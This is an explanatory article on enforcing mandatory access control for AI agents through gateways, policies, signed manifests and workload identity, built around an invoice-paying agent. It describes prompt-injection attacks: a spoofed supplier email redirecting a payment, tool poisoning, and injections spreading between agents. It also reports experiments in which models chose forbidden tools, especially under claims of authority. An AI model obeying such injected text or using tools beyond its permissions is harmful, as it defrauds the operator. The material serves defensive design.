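# Mandatory Access Control for AI Agents: Tool Policies, Signed Manifests and Workload Identity

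## Agents, tool calls and the basic terms of access control

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides which tools to call to carry out a task. The tools are ordinary software, such as functions that search a mailbox or move money. The model chooses its calls based on the text it is given, and some of that text comes from strangers, so a company that runs an agent needs a way to limit it that does not depend on the model interpreting everything correctly. One way is mandatory access control, in which an administrator sets rules that neither users nor programs can change. For agents, it relies on policies enforced by software outside the model, signed files that fix an agent's approved configuration, and credentials that show which agent is running. Much of the vocabulary comes from the operating-system security of the 1970s and 1980s and applies to agents with only small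 changes.

### How an agent acts

A language model only produces output; other software has to act on it. Anthropic's *How tool use works* and OpenAI's *Function calling*, the two laboratories' guides for developers, describe the same loop:

1. The application sends the model the user's task together with a list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description in plain language and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments that the tool takes.
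2. The model returns a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments.
3. The application reads the request and runs the operation, for example a database query.
4. The application sends the conversation back to the model with the result added.
5. The model returns either another tool call, which starts the cycle again from step 3, or a final answer.

Between steps 2 and 3, the tool call is only data, and no payment has been made. Every control on tool calls acts at this point, when software can still read the request, compare it with a rule and refuse it.

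An operator cannot always inspect each tool call before it runs. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, where several calls can take place before the operator's application receives any response. The operator can still decide whether to enable such a tool.

The model's context is the text it works from at each step. It holds the operator's instructions, the user's request, the tool descriptions and every result so far. The model receives a tool's description and results, but never its code. According to OpenAI, the definitions of its tools go into the system message, the part of the context where an operator normally puts its instructions. Whoever writes a tool's description can therefore write in the same place as the operator.

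### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting such applications to tools. Anthropic created it and released it as open source in November 2024, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs. By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software kits close to half a billion times a month, by the project's own count (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

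Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three roles: host, client and server. The host is the application that holds the conversation with the model. It creates a client for each connection, and each client communicates with exactly one server, which offers the tools. A client sends a `tools/list` request to learn what a server offers and a `tools/call` request to use a tool. The host keeps the full conversation so that each server receives only the information it needs. The host is also responsible for enforcing security policy.

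MCP does not check, before a tool call runs, whether the agent may use that tool with those arguments. The project acknowledges in its overview of the specification, Model Context Protocol, that the protocol cannot enforce its own security principles and that developers have to build the controls themselves. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) says there "should" always be a human who can deny a tool call, but in specifications "should" marks a recommendation. Microsoft, which publishes a toolkit to fill the gap, also complained about the missing check in April 2026.

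The July 2026 release helps a little by putting the tool's name in an HTTP header, where a gateway (a server that checks traffic between agents and tools) can read it without opening the request body. For a payment, the arguments matter more than the tool's name, but they are only in the body unless the tool's developer marks them for copying into headers.

### An invoice agent and a new bank account

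Take a company, example.org, that runs an agent to handle supplier invoices for an employee named Ana. The agent has four tools:

- `read_mail` returns messages from the invoice mailbox.
- `lookup_supplier` returns a supplier's record, including the bank account on file.
- `pay_invoice` transfers a given amount to a given account.
- `send_mail` sends a message to any address.

On Monday Ana asks the agent to pay the invoices that came in last week. The model calls `read_mail`, finds an invoice for 1,840 euros, calls `lookup_supplier` and then issues a request that looks like this in MCP's format, minus some routine metadata:

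```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "pay_invoice",
    "arguments": {
      "invoice": "INV-2041",
      "amount_eur": 1840,
      "account": "A-7001"
    }
  }
}
```

Account A-7001 is on file, and the payment is correct. The next message also carries an invoice from a known supplier, but it directs payment to a new account, B-9002. The supplier may have changed banks, or someone may have taken over its mailbox. If the model treats the request as part of its task, it issues the same kind of call with B-9002 in the last field, and `pay_invoice` sends the money, as its programmers intended it to do with any such call.

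If a thief wrote the message, it is a prompt injection, which is text that reaches the model as data or user input and makes it act against its operator's instructions. Fraudsters send similar emails to human clerks, and these sometimes work too. The agent's particular weakness is that it receives the supplier's sentence and Ana's sentence in one context, as text of the same kind. The attacker doesn't need a password or a flaw in example.org's software.

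Security engineers know the pattern from a much older program, a compiler that Hardy describes in *The Confused Deputy*. It ran at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, and it wrote debugging output to whatever file the user named. It also had the right to write in its own system directory so that it could record usage statistics, and Tymshare kept its billing file in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as the place for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had that right, and the billing information was lost. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to specify which one it was using for which file. He called such a program a confused deputy, meaning one that has rights of its own and ends up using them for someone who lacks them.

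The invoice agent fits the description closely. The sender of the email cannot move example.org's money but the agent can, and the email supplies the account number much as the user supplied the file name. Hardy's compiler was easier to fix in one respect, because it had separate code for statistics and for debugging output, and a programmer could attach the right authority to each. (Tymshare added a system call for this, and soon found that some programs needed more than two authorities.) An agent has no such separate code. The model composes each call from the whole context, and the finished request does not record whose words led to it.

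An obvious response is to give the agent fewer privileges that it could misuse. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) call this the principle of least privilege: every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They mainly wanted to limit the damage from accidents and errors, but the principle applies just as well to damage from deception.

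Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) turn the principle into a definition for agents in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*. Let *q* be the user's request and *T_q* the smallest set of actions that fulfils it. An action τ is a privilege escalation if τ ∉ *T_q*. Actions include their arguments, so a payment of 1,840 euros to A-7001 can belong to *T_q* while the same payment to B-9002 does not. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that often nobody knows *T_q* in advance. Ana's request does not list the payments, so the agent has to find them in the mail, where the attacker also writes. A practical rule can only approximate *T_q* beforehand, for instance by allowing payments only to accounts on file and messages only to addresses in the supplier register.

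Part of that outline can be built into the tool itself. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already knows. If `pay_invoice` fetched the account from the supplier register, the model could not pass it the attacker's account number. Example.org might still keep the argument, because suppliers sometimes change banks. The model would still choose the address and text for `send_mail`.

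### Subjects, objects and the two policy points

In access control, the subject is the person or program that asks for access, here the running invoice agent. The object is what the subject asks to access, such as a tool, a mailbox or a bank account. Authentication establishes who or what the subject is, and authorization determines what it may do to the object. Saltzer and Schroeder picture a wall around each object, with a guarded door. The guard must be able to recognise visitors and know which of them may enter.

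The supplier's email shows the difference between the guard's two jobs, authentication and authorization. The call that pays B-9002 comes from the real invoice agent with genuine credentials, so authentication correctly succeeds. Only an authorization rule that checks the account number can stop the call. The rule must also name its object unambiguously. MCP tool names are unique at best within one server, and two servers may give themselves the same name, so a rule about `pay_invoice` must identify the server as well as the tool.

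In software, the guard usually has two parts. The policy enforcement point intercepts the call and enforces the decision. The policy decision point evaluates the rules and returns allow or deny. At example.org, the gateway is the enforcement point. It holds the payment request, passes the agent's identity, the tool and the arguments to the decision point, and then forwards the request to the payment server or returns a refusal to the agent. Both parts can run in a single process, but separating them lets a company keep its rules in one place while many gateways apply them.

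### Hashes and digital signatures

The rules and the list of tools an agent may use are files. Checking against them offers little protection if someone can alter them unnoticed, and two cryptographic techniques guard against that.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length value called its hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash as a given file, and brute force would take on the order of 2^256 attempts. If example.org records the hash of the file that lists its agent's four tools and someone later adds a fifth, the new file's hash will not match the record. However, a hash doesn't show who created it, so this check won't detect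 an intruder who replaces both the file and the recorded hash.

A digital signature ties the file to a signer, who has a secret private key and a matching public key that anyone may have. In the usual scheme, a signing algorithm computes the signature *s* = Sign(*private key*, H(*m*)) from the private key and the hash of the file *m*. A second algorithm, Verify(*public key*, *m*, *s*), returns true or false. Nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes without the private key, and a signature for one file fails on any other. A gateway that has example.org's public key can therefore accept a tool list from an untrusted disk or network. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes, but the signer may have read them carelessly, and the agent now running may not be the one in the file.

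### Who may be hostile

A threat model is a description of who might attack a system and what each attacker controls. The sender of an email controls only text, as does anyone who can write to a database the agent reads, such as a supplier who can edit the notes in its own record.

A tool's publisher controls the description that goes into the model's context, the tool's code and the results it returns. Microsoft's list of risks in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) includes tool poisoning, which hides instructions in tool descriptions, and servers whose names imitate trusted ones. The MCP specification requires clients to treat a tool's annotations, which are its publisher's statements about how it behaves, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A check on calls can keep the agent from using a hostile tool or limit the data that tool receives, but once a call goes through, the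 tool's code can do whatever its own rights permit.

Attacks can also come through messages from other agents. Suppose example.org also runs an agent that answers suppliers' questions and can write to the invoice agent. This second agent has no right to pay anyone, but an injection that compromises it can spread to the invoice agent, which can make payments and would again be a confused deputy. An agent from an outside developer may also arrive with hostile instructions in its configuration. Ji and colleagues go through every type of input and action in their formal model and find five routes of attack: the user's query, tool results, databases, messages between agents, and calls by third-party agents. They include the user's query because users can be hostile too, which is one reason for rules that Ana cannot waive.

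They assume that tools come from a trusted source and that an agent oversteps only when hostile input prompts it. A company that installs tools from strangers cannot make the first assumption, and the second depends on the model behaving well. Microsoft tested a model under written safety instructions alone, using 45 adversarial and 15 ordinary prompts, and measured a violation rate of 26.67%. The test was small, Microsoft has a remedy to offer, and the result mostly concerns provoked failures, so it is weak evidence of what a model does unprompted. The cause matters less for access control, because an injected call, an honest mistake and a deliberate misuse can all reach the gateway as the same request. The cautious assumption is that the model may send any request.

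Example.org still has to trust the administrators who write the rules, and the gateway and decision point that apply them. The gateway and decision point together must act as a reference monitor, a check that every access passes through, that nobody can tamper with and that is small enough to verify. Example.org also trusts whoever keeps the private signing key, the authority that issues credentials to its agents, the payment server, and the operating system and hardware these systems run on. An attacker who takes over any one of these can defeat at least part of the protection.

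When a payment request reaches the gateway, example.org needs to know what the invoice agent may do, what was approved under that name, and what is actually running at the other end of the connection. A policy outside the model defines what the agent may do, for instance with a rule that payments go only to accounts on file. A signed manifest records what example.org approved, in a machine-readable file that states what the agent consists of and which tools it may use. To identify what is running, the gateway relies on workload identity, a credential that a running program receives based on evidence from the platform beneath it. Workload identity is most often discussed in terms of the SPIFFE standard.

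## What makes a control mandatory rather than discretionary

Whether a control is mandatory or discretionary depends on who can override it. Example.org has a rule that payments go only to accounts on file. It can put this rule in the agent's instructions, in a settings file, in a dialog that Ana answers, or at the gateway. The wording may be the same in each place, but who can override the rule depends on where it is.

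### The definitions

The terms "mandatory" and "discretionary" come from US military computing, and the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, a Department of Defense standard from the 1980s, defines both in its *Glossary*. Discretionary access control restricts access according to who the subject is or which groups it belongs to, and a subject that has a permission can pass it on to others. Mandatory access control compares a label, which records how sensitive the information is, with the subject's clearance, which is its formal authorization to see information of that sensitivity. Under mandatory control, someone who writes a document labelled "secret" can't show it to a colleague who lacks the clearance, even for a good reason.

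"Mandatory" has since acquired a broader sense, and the online glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, includes both senses. Under NIST's *mandatory access control (MAC)*, one definition repeats the military wording about labels and clearances. Another requires only that a central authority makes the decisions and that users cannot change access rights. NIST's *discretionary access control (DAC)* leaves the decision to the object's owner. An earlier NIST text, reproduced in *AC 3(3)* by the security company Tenable, treated "mandatory" as a synonym of "nondiscretionary" and expressly went beyond historical uses such as the Bell-LaPadula model of military secrecy. *Mandatory Access Control*, from the US research organisation MITRE, also has a central authority set the rules, but it ties the term to the kernel, the core of an operating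 system, so a gateway for tool calls would not qualify under that definition.

The most exact version is in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards. It lists five things that a mandatory policy forbids to a subject that has received access. For the invoice agent they would look like this:

| A subject may not | So the invoice agent may not |
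|---|---|
| pass information to unauthorized subjects or objects | mail one supplier's bank details to another |
| grant its privileges to other subjects | let the agent that answers suppliers' questions use `pay_invoice` |
| change security attributes | relabel an outside email from "untrusted" to "trusted" |
| choose the security attributes of new objects | save text from that email as a "trusted" note |
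| change the rules | add B-9002 to the permitted accounts |

The catalogue defines discretionary control with the same five items, and a policy that lets subjects do even one of them is discretionary. A gateway that checks every payment but lets `send_mail` write to any address fails on the first row, even if neither Ana nor the agent can change its rules, so it is mandatory only in the broad sense. The rule about accounts on file is also mandatory in the broad sense, because it works without clearances or secrecy labels.

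NIST lets an organisation exempt trusted subjects from some or all of the five constraints. These subjects get only the privileges their work requires. Example.org needs at least one trusted subject, because somebody has to enter new bank accounts in the supplier register.

### A program that borrows its user's rights

Discretionary control can fail even when every owner is careful. Jordan (1987), in *A Guide to Understanding Discretionary Access Control in Trusted Systems*, traces this to a "fundamental flaw": on most systems, a program inherits the rights of the user it runs for.

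In Jordan's example, a user named Doe keeps a sensitive file that only he may read. Another user, Drake, writes a useful utility with a hidden function that copies Doe's file, and persuades Doe to run it. The utility runs with Doe's rights, so it can read the file. It writes the contents to a second file, which Drake has set up so that Doe's programs can write to it and Drake's can read it. Each access complies with the permissions, and Doe notices nothing. A program like this, with a useful function and a hidden one that exploits its user's rights, is called a Trojan horse.

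Jordan then adds a mandatory rule with two levels. Doe and his file are "sensitive", Drake and his file are "non-sensitive", and a process at the sensitive level cannot write to a non-sensitive file. When Doe runs the utility again, it takes on his level and the system refuses the copy. Drake has still deceived Doe, but the deception fails because Doe cannot waive the rule. The rule only stops leaks, though. The utility could still overwrite Doe's own file, which is at the same level. Wrong payments are a greater risk to Example.org than leaks, so it needs different rules from Doe's.

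An agent is in some ways harder to secure than the utility. Drake's hidden function was in the code before Doe ran it, so Jordan could recommend testing and trusted distribution to keep such code out. The invoice agent's code may contain nothing malicious, and inspecting it beforehand cannot reveal a harmful instruction that arrives later by email.

### One rule in SELinux

Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux), which the US National Security Agency first developed, brings mandatory control to ordinary servers. According to Red Hat's *Getting started with SELinux*, a guide from a company that sells a version of Linux, every process and every resource has a label, and the most important part of the label is usually its type. The web server's process has the type `httpd_t`, and the pages it serves have the type `httpd_sys_content_t`. In the syntax of Gentoo Wiki's *SELinux/Type enforcement*, a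 rule connecting them is a single line:

```
allow httpd_t httpd_sys_content_t:file read;
```

A textbook chapter from Pearson names the four elements of a type enforcement rule: the source type, the target type, the class of object and the permission. For example, a rule may allow processes of the web server's type to read files of the web-page type.

SELinux refuses any access that no rule allows. The web server therefore can't alter its pages, even where ordinary Linux permissions would let it, as Red Hat's *Types* points out. It can't open the files in the `/tmp` directory either, because no rule connects the two types. An intruder who takes over the web server gets the web server's normal access, which doesn't include reading people's home directories. Linux's ordinary permissions, which are discretionary, still apply. The system checks them first, and SELinux can only refuse what they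 would have allowed.

Administrators can write such a policy without predicting what a compromised web server will attempt, and example.org can do the same for its agent. An equivalent, invented rule might read `allow invoice_agent_t payment_tool_t:tool call;`. SELinux intercepts kernel operations, such as opening a file, and at that level a payment to A-7001 looks the same as one to B-9002, so only software that reads tool calls can tell them apart.

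SELinux also has limits that any mandatory system for agents is likely to share. The root user can run `setenforce 0` to switch it to permissive mode, which logs violations without stopping them. A mandatory policy also restricts only the processes it covers. Red Hat's *Targeted Policy* notes that Linux users run unconfined by default, so if Ana started an agent from her own login, SELinux would probably restrict it very little until an administrator assigned it its own type.

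### Roles and attributes

The terms "role-based" and "attribute-based" often appear next to "mandatory" and "discretionary", but they describe how administrators write a rule rather than who can change it. Role-based access control grants rights by job, so at example.org anyone with the "accounts payable" role has the right to pay invoices. Attribute-based access control checks properties of the subject, the action, the resource and the circumstances, for instance that the caller is the invoice agent, that the account is on file and that it is a working day. NIST states that an organisation can implement either one in mandatory or discretionary form.

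A rule that depends on the "accounts payable" role is mandatory for a user if only the security team can assign that role, and discretionary if the user can give it to any agent they start.

When a rule depends on attributes, the people who can edit the attribute data may have discretion over its outcome. The rule about accounts on file refers to the supplier register, so anyone who can edit an account number there can redirect example.org's payments without changing the rule. If suppliers can update their own bank details through a web form, a thief who has taken over a supplier's mailbox may be able to change them too. Example.org therefore has to protect the register as carefully as the rules.

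### Who holds discretion over an agent

For Jordan, the person with discretion was the user. With an agent, at least four parties could have discretion. The model chooses each call. Ana starts the agent and answers its questions. The developer writes its instructions and connects its tools, and Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* warns that adding a tool can change an agent's behaviour significantly. The organisation runs the gateway.

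Let *O* be the set of calls that the organisation's rules allow, *D* the set that the developer's configuration allows, and *U* the set that Ana has permitted. If software outside the model requires all three, the calls open to the agent are

*E* = *O* ∩ *D* ∩ *U*

and the model picks from *E*. Whatever the developer connects and whatever Ana clicks, *E* remains a subset of *O*. This is the usual arrangement when an organisation combines the two kinds of control, and NIST specifies that the mandatory rules take precedence. Discretion inside *O* is useful. Ana can, for example, stop the agent from paying a supplier whose invoice she disputes.

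A rule can thus be mandatory for one party and discretionary for another. It is mandatory for everyone who cannot change, suspend or bypass it. If the agent can do any of these, so can anyone whose text reaches the agent. In a small company the developer may also administer the gateway, in which case the gateway's rules bind Ana and the agent but not the developer. NIST's remedy is dual authorization, which requires two people to approve a sensitive action, in this case a change to the rules.

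### Five controls put to the test

An allowlist in the prompt, such as a sentence telling the model to use only `read_mail` and `lookup_supplier`, leaves compliance entirely to the model's discretion. The model may usually comply, but Microsoft's small test showed that it doesn't always. No software checks a call against the list before the call runs, so the list is, strictly speaking, neither mandatory nor discretionary access control.

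A settings file is a real control if the application refuses calls to tools that are not in it. But if example.org gives the agent a new tool for saving attachments, and that tool can write to the directory that contains the settings, the agent can extend its own list of tools. This is the last item in NIST's list of prohibitions. A strict NIST control for such files bars access to security settings except when the system is offline, such as during maintenance. For example.org, it may be enough to keep the file where the agent's process cannot write.

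An "always allow" button gives Ana discretion. If she clicks it while reviewing a payment of 1,840 euros to A-7001, she also permits every later call of `pay_invoice`, including one to B-9002. This gives a standing right to a program whose actions strangers can influence. The potential harm depends on whether the organisation has set a limit that the button cannot override.

An agent that runs under Ana's own account puts her in Doe's position. The operating system treats them as one user, so it can't refuse the agent anything it allows Ana, and the agent can change any settings that she can. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post on agent identity, describes this arrangement as common and convenient for software development and office work, but warns that such an agent can impersonate its user and gets broad access. A mandatory rule on Ana's account would still bind the agent, but it would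 have to allow everything Ana does in her job. NIST suggests running local agents in a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container, which gives the agent narrower access than its user has.

The remaining case is a deny rule at Google Cloud. In its documentation as of February 2026, an administrator can attach a deny policy to a single project, to a folder or to the whole organisation. The sample policy covers all callers, denies them the permission to call MCP tools, and applies under this condition:

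```
api.getAttribute('mcp.googleapis.com/tool.isReadOnly', false) == false
```

A call to any tool without the "read-only" annotation fails with an error, and neither a prompt nor a button on Ana's screen can change that. The rule is mandatory for the agent, Ana and every developer without permission to edit deny policies. Attaching the policy to the organisation gives it the widest coverage, but example.org still has to check who has that permission.

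Whoever annotates the tools still has some discretion here. If that is the tool's publisher, they can get a tool that writes data past the rule by marking it as read-only. An administrator should be as wary of such annotations as MCP requires clients to be. The sample rule would suit an agent that only looks things up, but it is too blunt for the invoice agent because it would block `pay_invoice` and `send_mail` completely. Google Cloud offers one more attribute for these policies, the ID of the client that makes the call, but neither attribute covers the account number.

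### The argument for mandatory rules

The case for putting an agent's tools under mandatory control has four steps:

1. Text from outsiders can steer the agent's choice of tool calls.
2. A right that the agent may use at will is therefore open to whoever writes that text.
3. Text does not change a rule that lies beyond the reach of both the agent and its user.
4. Tools with serious consequences therefore need rules of this kind.

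The last step also depends on the judgement that misuse of the tool would be worse than the trouble of writing rules and sometimes refusing a legitimate call. That is plausible for `pay_invoice` and `send_mail`, whose effects example.org may be unable to reverse. It is much less plausible for `lookup_supplier`, as long as `send_mail` can't send the results to strangers.

Someone might reject the first premise on the ground that models are getting better at resisting prompt injection. NIST wrote in 2026 that "model-only" guardrails are "not yet fully equipped" for the security problems of agents. It gave no measurements, and "not yet" leaves open that they may be one day. But the argument survives a good deal of improvement, because an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds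 is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at one in a thousand and *n* at 1,000, that comes to about 63%. These numbers are illustrative, and real attempts are not independent, since a model that ignores one email will probably ignore a copy of it. But attackers can vary their attempts and keep what works. For a tool that can do little damage, a low enough *p* would make mandatory rules more trouble than they are worth. To go without them for payments, example.org would have to know that *p* is tiny even against attacks nobody has tried yet, which tests on known attacks can't establish.

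The second premise is Jordan's flaw again, with an email in place of the utility. The third premise puts the rule beyond the user's reach as well, even though Ana is honest and wants the right suppliers paid, because an attacker who steers the agent can also reach her through it. The agent might report that the supplier has confirmed its new account and ask her to approve the payment, and she would read the thief's story in her own assistant's words. NIST raises a related concern about elicitation, an MCP feature that lets an agent ask its user for more input. The feature is useful for clarifying a task, but an agent could also use it to request Ana's password.

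A mandatory control can still fail if an administrator makes a mistake. The *Glossary* defines a trusted computing base as all the mechanisms that enforce a security policy, and says they work only if administrators enter the right parameters. Premise 3 guarantees that an attacker's text cannot change a rule, but the rule may have been wrong from the start. If an administrator allows payments to any account, the gateway will allow the call that pays B-9002 every time.

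An administrator's mistake is easier to deal with than a model's. It is in a file, where a colleague can find it before an attack, and it doesn't vary with the wording of an email. If the system refuses by default, a forgotten permission blocks a payment, and the user will complain. A second layer of control can catch some other mistakes. In Red Hat's example, an administrator forgets to limit which machines may exchange records with a name server, the software that translates internet names into addresses. SELinux's default policy still prevents false updates to the server's files by that route. Deliberate mistakes are harder to deal with, such as when an administrator tired of complaints switches a system to permissive mode and leaves it there.

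### Exceptions and human approval

Suppliers do change banks, so a rule without exceptions would block legitimate payments. Mandatory control allows exceptions, but someone other than the agent and its user must decide them. NIST describes an audited override, in which people in defined roles may bypass the controls under defined conditions while the system records what they do. Its examples of such conditions are a threat to human life and an event that endangers an organisation's critical work. A supplier's new bank account is hardly that serious, and an override that staff used every week would soon become the normal procedure.

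The usual exception for agents is human approval, where the application pauses and asks the user whether the call may run. This exception is discretionary because the user can waive the restriction for that call. An administrator can require the application to ask, as with the "ask" option in Ji and colleagues' SEAgent system, but the user still decides whether the call runs.

A user's approval may give limited protection. NIST warns of "consent fatigue", in which users who are asked too often by an agent learn to click "allow" by reflex to keep their work moving. Similarly, in some attacks on logins, criminals send a person so many confirmation requests that the person eventually accepts one. NIST offers no figures for users of agents, so the size of the effect is unknown, but the mechanism is plausible. If Ana approves 200 payments a month and one is fraudulent, "allow" is the right answer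 for the other 199, so she has little reason to study each request closely, and the log will show that she consented to the fraudulent payment.

Asking Ana fewer questions would help. If the gateway passes payments to accounts on file without asking, she sees a question only when something is unusual. NIST also mentions "flight plans", which model providers are developing so that a user can approve a set of actions in advance. These don't suit Ana's task well because her request doesn't list the payments.

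It also matters which software asks for approval. The request should come through what the *Glossary* calls a trusted path, a channel that connects a person directly to the trusted part of the system and that other software cannot imitate. At example.org, the gateway would display the account number and the amount from the request it is holding. If the agent writes the question instead, Ana may approve a description that doesn't match the call.

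example.org can handle a new bank account without Ana's approval. The gateway refuses the payment to B-9002 and notifies the clerk who maintains the supplier register. The clerk calls the supplier on the number already on file, not the one in the email. If the supplier confirms the change, the clerk enters the new account, and the agent's next request passes under the same rule as any other payment.

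## Why the check must sit outside the model

Example.org's rule that payments go only to accounts on file has no effect until something applies it to each payment. A language model does not meet the standard that security engineers have had since 1972 for components that enforce access rules, although it seems a natural candidate because it can read the payment rule and composes every call.

### Anderson's three requirements

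The standard comes from a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Reporting for a panel of experts, Anderson (1972) wrote in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* that no system on the market could do this safely. Existing defences kept outsiders away from the machine, but the panel worried more about a "malicious user", someone with a legitimate account who could write programs to attack the operating system.

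The panel proposed building systems around a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. Anderson sets three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- It must be tamper-proof, because a user who can alter it can obtain any access.
- It must always be invoked. If the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same requirements.
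- It must be small enough to verify, through analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured". Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But a program had to call the operating system to read or write a file, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system could not itself serve as the monitor, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it. Anderson also put little trust in break-in tests as proof of security, because a failed attempt does not show whether the system is secure.

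### A language model as its own guard

Suppose example.org puts the rule about accounts in the prompt and relies on the model to apply it. Nothing forces the model to consult the rule before a call, so the check is not always invoked. It isn't tamper-proof either, because the supplier's email can directly influence the model's decision. Nor can testing fully verify the check, because nobody can try every text that the model might read. Passing a thousand tests doesn't prove that the model will always apply the rule, much as a failed break-in doesn't prove that Anderson's system is secure.

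Better training would reduce the number of failures, but disobedience is only part of the problem. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) points out that a model cannot tell from a stored message's content whether its claim to authority is genuine. A note in a supplier's record saying that Ana has approved account B-9002 reads the same whether or not she has. Software outside the model can check for the approval in a place where only Ana can record one.

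*ClawLess* (2026) assumes that agents "will eventually be lured to become malicious". This is a sensible design assumption because a monitor built on it does not depend on the model behaving well, though it is too pessimistic as a prediction about every agent.

An ordinary program can come much closer to Anderson's standard. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes ARM, a proxy that relays all traffic between the model and the tool server. ARM runs in a separate process, where the agent cannot change its rules. It passes each call through four layers of fixed checks, any of which can block the call. However, the claim that ARM is always invoked depends on the deployment, because the proxy's code cannot stop someone from connecting the agent to a tool by another route.

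*Agenra* (2026) focuses on verification. Its monitor makes decisions using a core written in Lean, a language that lets programmers attach machine-checked proofs to their code. The proofs cover how the monitor applies its policy, but the monitor does not enforce requirements missing from that policy.

### One payment through a gateway

Ana's first payment passes through example.org's gateway as follows:

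1. The agent starts and sends the gateway a `tools/list` request. The gateway checks the agent's credential and collects tool definitions from the servers behind it.
2. The gateway removes every tool that the policy does not grant to this agent. The payment server may also offer a tool for changing payment limits, but the agent receives only its usual four.
3. Ana makes her request. The model answers with a call to `pay_invoice` for 1,840 euros to A-7001, and the agent's software sends it to the gateway as a `tools/call` request.
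4. The gateway holds the call until the decision point has evaluated it, arguments included, and answered allow or deny.
5. If the answer is allow, the gateway forwards the call to the payment server under its own credentials and returns the result. If the answer is deny, the payment server never receives the call, and the agent gets an error.
6. The gateway writes the request, the decision and the outcome to a log.

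An agent's software must be able to tell a refusal from a result. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that returns refusals as protocol errors so that the software can't confuse the two. An invoice agent that mistook a refused payment for a completed one might tell the supplier that the money was on its way.

The gateway also needs a default for when the decision point does not respond. *Mandato* (2026), a design for an MCP proxy, has the enforcement point refuse the call (fail closed). Example.org would then be unable to make payments during an outage. Allowing the call would be worse, because anyone who could overload the decision point could disable the rules.

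The log can use hashes to expose later changes. In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers the previous hash as well as the new record:

*h_i* = H(*h_(i−1)* ‖ *r_i*)

Here *r_i* is the record of call *i*, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. Anyone who alters an old record changes its hash and every hash after it. But an intruder who can rewrite the whole log can recompute all the hashes, and Kodathala notes that example.org would detect this only if it kept the latest hash somewhere else. Refused calls belong in the log too, because a refused payment to B-9002 gives the security team a reason to look at the email that prompted it.

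### Checking both the list and the call

The gateway refuses forbidden calls in step 4. Filtering the list in step 2 is still useful because it keeps the descriptions of unneeded tools out of the model's context, along with any hostile instructions a publisher has hidden in them. It also saves the model from choosing tools that the gateway would refuse.

*GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found signs that the list of tools a model sees affects security. It compared seven MCP gateways on 524 tasks and added up to 1,500 irrelevant tools from real servers. Some gateways gave the model the complete list, while others gave it a few search tools to find what it needed. With GPT-5.4, the stronger of the two models tested, both designs did about equally well on ordinary tasks. Indirect attacks, which reach the model through tools or its environment, succeeded substantially less often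 with the search design, and nearly all the difference came from attacks planted in tools.

A search function doesn't control access, however, because the agent can still find and call every tool behind it. A filtered list isn't enough either, because the model may name a tool that was never on the list, after inventing the name or reading it in an email. A hostile program on the agent's machine can also send a `tools/call` request without asking for a list. Nor can a list filter arguments, which don't exist until the call. `pay_invoice` belongs on the invoice agent's list, and only the check in step 4 can tell A-7001 from B-9002.

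### The experiment in *Prompts Don't Protect*

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, May 2026) compared instructions in a prompt with a filtered list of tools. It used a registry of 507 tools in MCP format. Each tool had a domain label, such as payments, analytics or identity, and each agent's role permitted one domain.

Uppala wrote 200 tasks in which the most relevant tool lay in a forbidden domain. A quarter of them requested the forbidden operation outright and a quarter only implied it. Another 50 claimed a higher rank or special permission, and the last 50 began with a harmless step that led to a forbidden one. Three models attempted every task under three conditions. In the first they received the tools of both domains without guidance. In the second they received the same tools and a prompt that listed the permitted ones by name and prohibited all others. In the third a proxy removed the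 forbidden tools before the model received the list. The models chose a forbidden tool in these shares of the tasks:

| Model | No guidance | Allowlist in the prompt | Filtered list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

Claims of authority worked best on Claude Haiku 4.5, which chose a forbidden tool in 96% of those tasks without guidance and in 22% with the allowlist. The allowlist helped Llama a lot but Qwen only a little, so an operator couldn't have predicted its effect from the wording of the prompt.

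The first column is easy to misread because Uppala's abstract attributes rates of 48 to 68% to models that were told not to use the tools, while the results give those rates for models without any guidance. A model that picks the most suitable tool when nobody has listed the permitted ones is hardly disobeying, so the second column is the fair measure of how well prompts work as access control.

Even that column probably overstates the problem for some models, because Uppala's setup forced them to choose a tool every time. In a further test, Uppala let the models decline and gave them 100 requests that no permitted tool could fulfil. With only the allowlist, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no tool call for 99% of these requests, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. The two tests used different requests, so they are only loosely comparable, but forced choice may account for much of Haiku's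 11.5%. It is a less convincing explanation for Qwen's and Llama's results.

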